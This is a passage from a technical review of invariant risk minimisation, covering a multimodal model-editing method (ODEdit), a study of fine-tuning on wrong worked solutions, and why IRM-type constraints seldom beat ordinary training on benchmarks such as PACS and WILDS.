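*Generalizable Multimodal Large Language Model Editing via Invariant Trajectory Learning* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a term. Model editing corrects a fact in a trained model without retraining the whole model, and the models here take both images and text. A good edit changes the answer to the original question, carries over to rephrased questions and leaves unrelated answers alone. The paper's method, ODEdit, is added to existing editing methods and has a loss for each of these aims.

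ODEdit then adds Lai and Wang's total-variation form of the IRM penalty. A second set of trained parameters sets the weight on the penalty, as in the later version by Wang, Lai and Zhong. This resembles the primal-dual loop, except that it has no tolerance.

Su and colleagues added ODEdit to four editing methods and tested each on two models and two tasks, with four scores per combination. Of the 64 scores, 48 rose, 10 fell and 6 stayed the same. Most of the gains were under three points. The largest was for the editing method WISE on MiniGPT-4, where the score for leaving answers to unrelated image questions unchanged rose from 52.2% to 62.1%. The score for rephrased questions fell from 100% to 97.5% in the same test.

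How much the IRM-type penalty contributed is unclear. Adding ODEdit to the editing method UniKE raised the score for rephrased questions from 87.2% to 89.3%. When Su and colleagues removed the loss that aligns the model's internal representations of original and rephrased questions, the score fell to 86.6%, slightly below UniKE alone, so the alignment loss seems to account for the gain. They also tried fixed penalty weights and found that 0.0001 was too weak and 0.01 harmed three of the scores, while the learned weight worked best. Memory use rose considerably, from 14.8 to 36.1 gigabytes for one combination of model and editing method.

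The safety-alignment method of Wang, Yao and colleagues, discussed alongside V-REx, also enforces a constraint, since it penalises differences in risk between forms of the same request.

In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) use IRM only to interpret their results. They fine-tuned language models on worked solutions from a stronger model and compared solutions that ended in a correct answer with ones that ended in a wrong answer. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, trained on mathematics, scored about 53.5% on mathematics tests with either kind of solution. On general reasoning tests, which were outside the training domain, it averaged 66.2% after training on wrong solutions and 51.4% after training on correct ones. Across five models, training on wrong solutions led to scores on those tests that were 12 points higher on average.

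Their explanation is that different kinds of error act like environments, so the model learns reasoning that is sound in all of them. But the training loss has no term that compares kinds of error, and the experiments do not measure whether any relation is the same across them. In the mathematics data, 71% of the wrong solutions also fall into just one of the nine error categories, so the errors are less varied than the explanation suggests.

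Tian and colleagues also propose a weighted loss for training on correct and wrong solutions together. It gives more weight to examples whose loss has fallen little since the previous pass through the data. This raised the 7-billion-parameter model's general reasoning average from 65.6% to 67.3%. The improvement supports reweighting slow-learning examples, but it does not directly show whether an IRM constraint would help.

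### Why the gains are small

The kind of shift explains much of the pattern. PACS mostly involves covariate shift, since a sketch of a dog and a photograph of a dog have the same label. Under covariate shift, IRM has no expected advantage over ERM, even with unlimited data. In the coloured datasets, the relation between a feature and the label reverses, and IRM outperformed ERM by 34 to 46 points in Yoshida and Slavakis's experiments.

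A related problem arises when training environments barely overlap. Photographs and sketches share almost no inputs, so a flexible network can satisfy the constraint by treating each style separately, as it can with the marked X-rays.

The number of environments seems to matter less than how much they differ. In Yoshida and Slavakis's simulated regression, IRMv1 had an error of 0.68 with three environments whose standard deviations were between 0.1 and 1, but 1.18 with five environments between 0.1 and 0.5. On iWildCam, IRMv1 scored half as much as ERM even with more than 200 training cameras as environments. Dividing the data among so many cameras leaves few pictures for each, which makes the OOD terms noisy.

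Poor optimisation convincingly explains the worst results, such as those on RxRx1 and the 13.1% on FMoW, but it explains less convincingly why well-trained constrained models seldom beat ERM by much. PAIR uses a more careful solver than the fixed-weight sum, yet it gains less than two percentage points on each WILDS dataset scored in per cent, except Camelyon17, where scores are noisy.

Pretrained features may also narrow the gap by improving ERM. A network pretrained on millions of varied images may recognise a new visual style without any constraint. However, pretraining does not identify which features will stay predictive in new environments, and ERM still scored only 25.1% in the worst group of Colored MNIST in Medina and colleagues' experiments. None of the comparisons above varies only pretraining, so it is unknown how much pretraining affects the benefit of IRM or V-REx.
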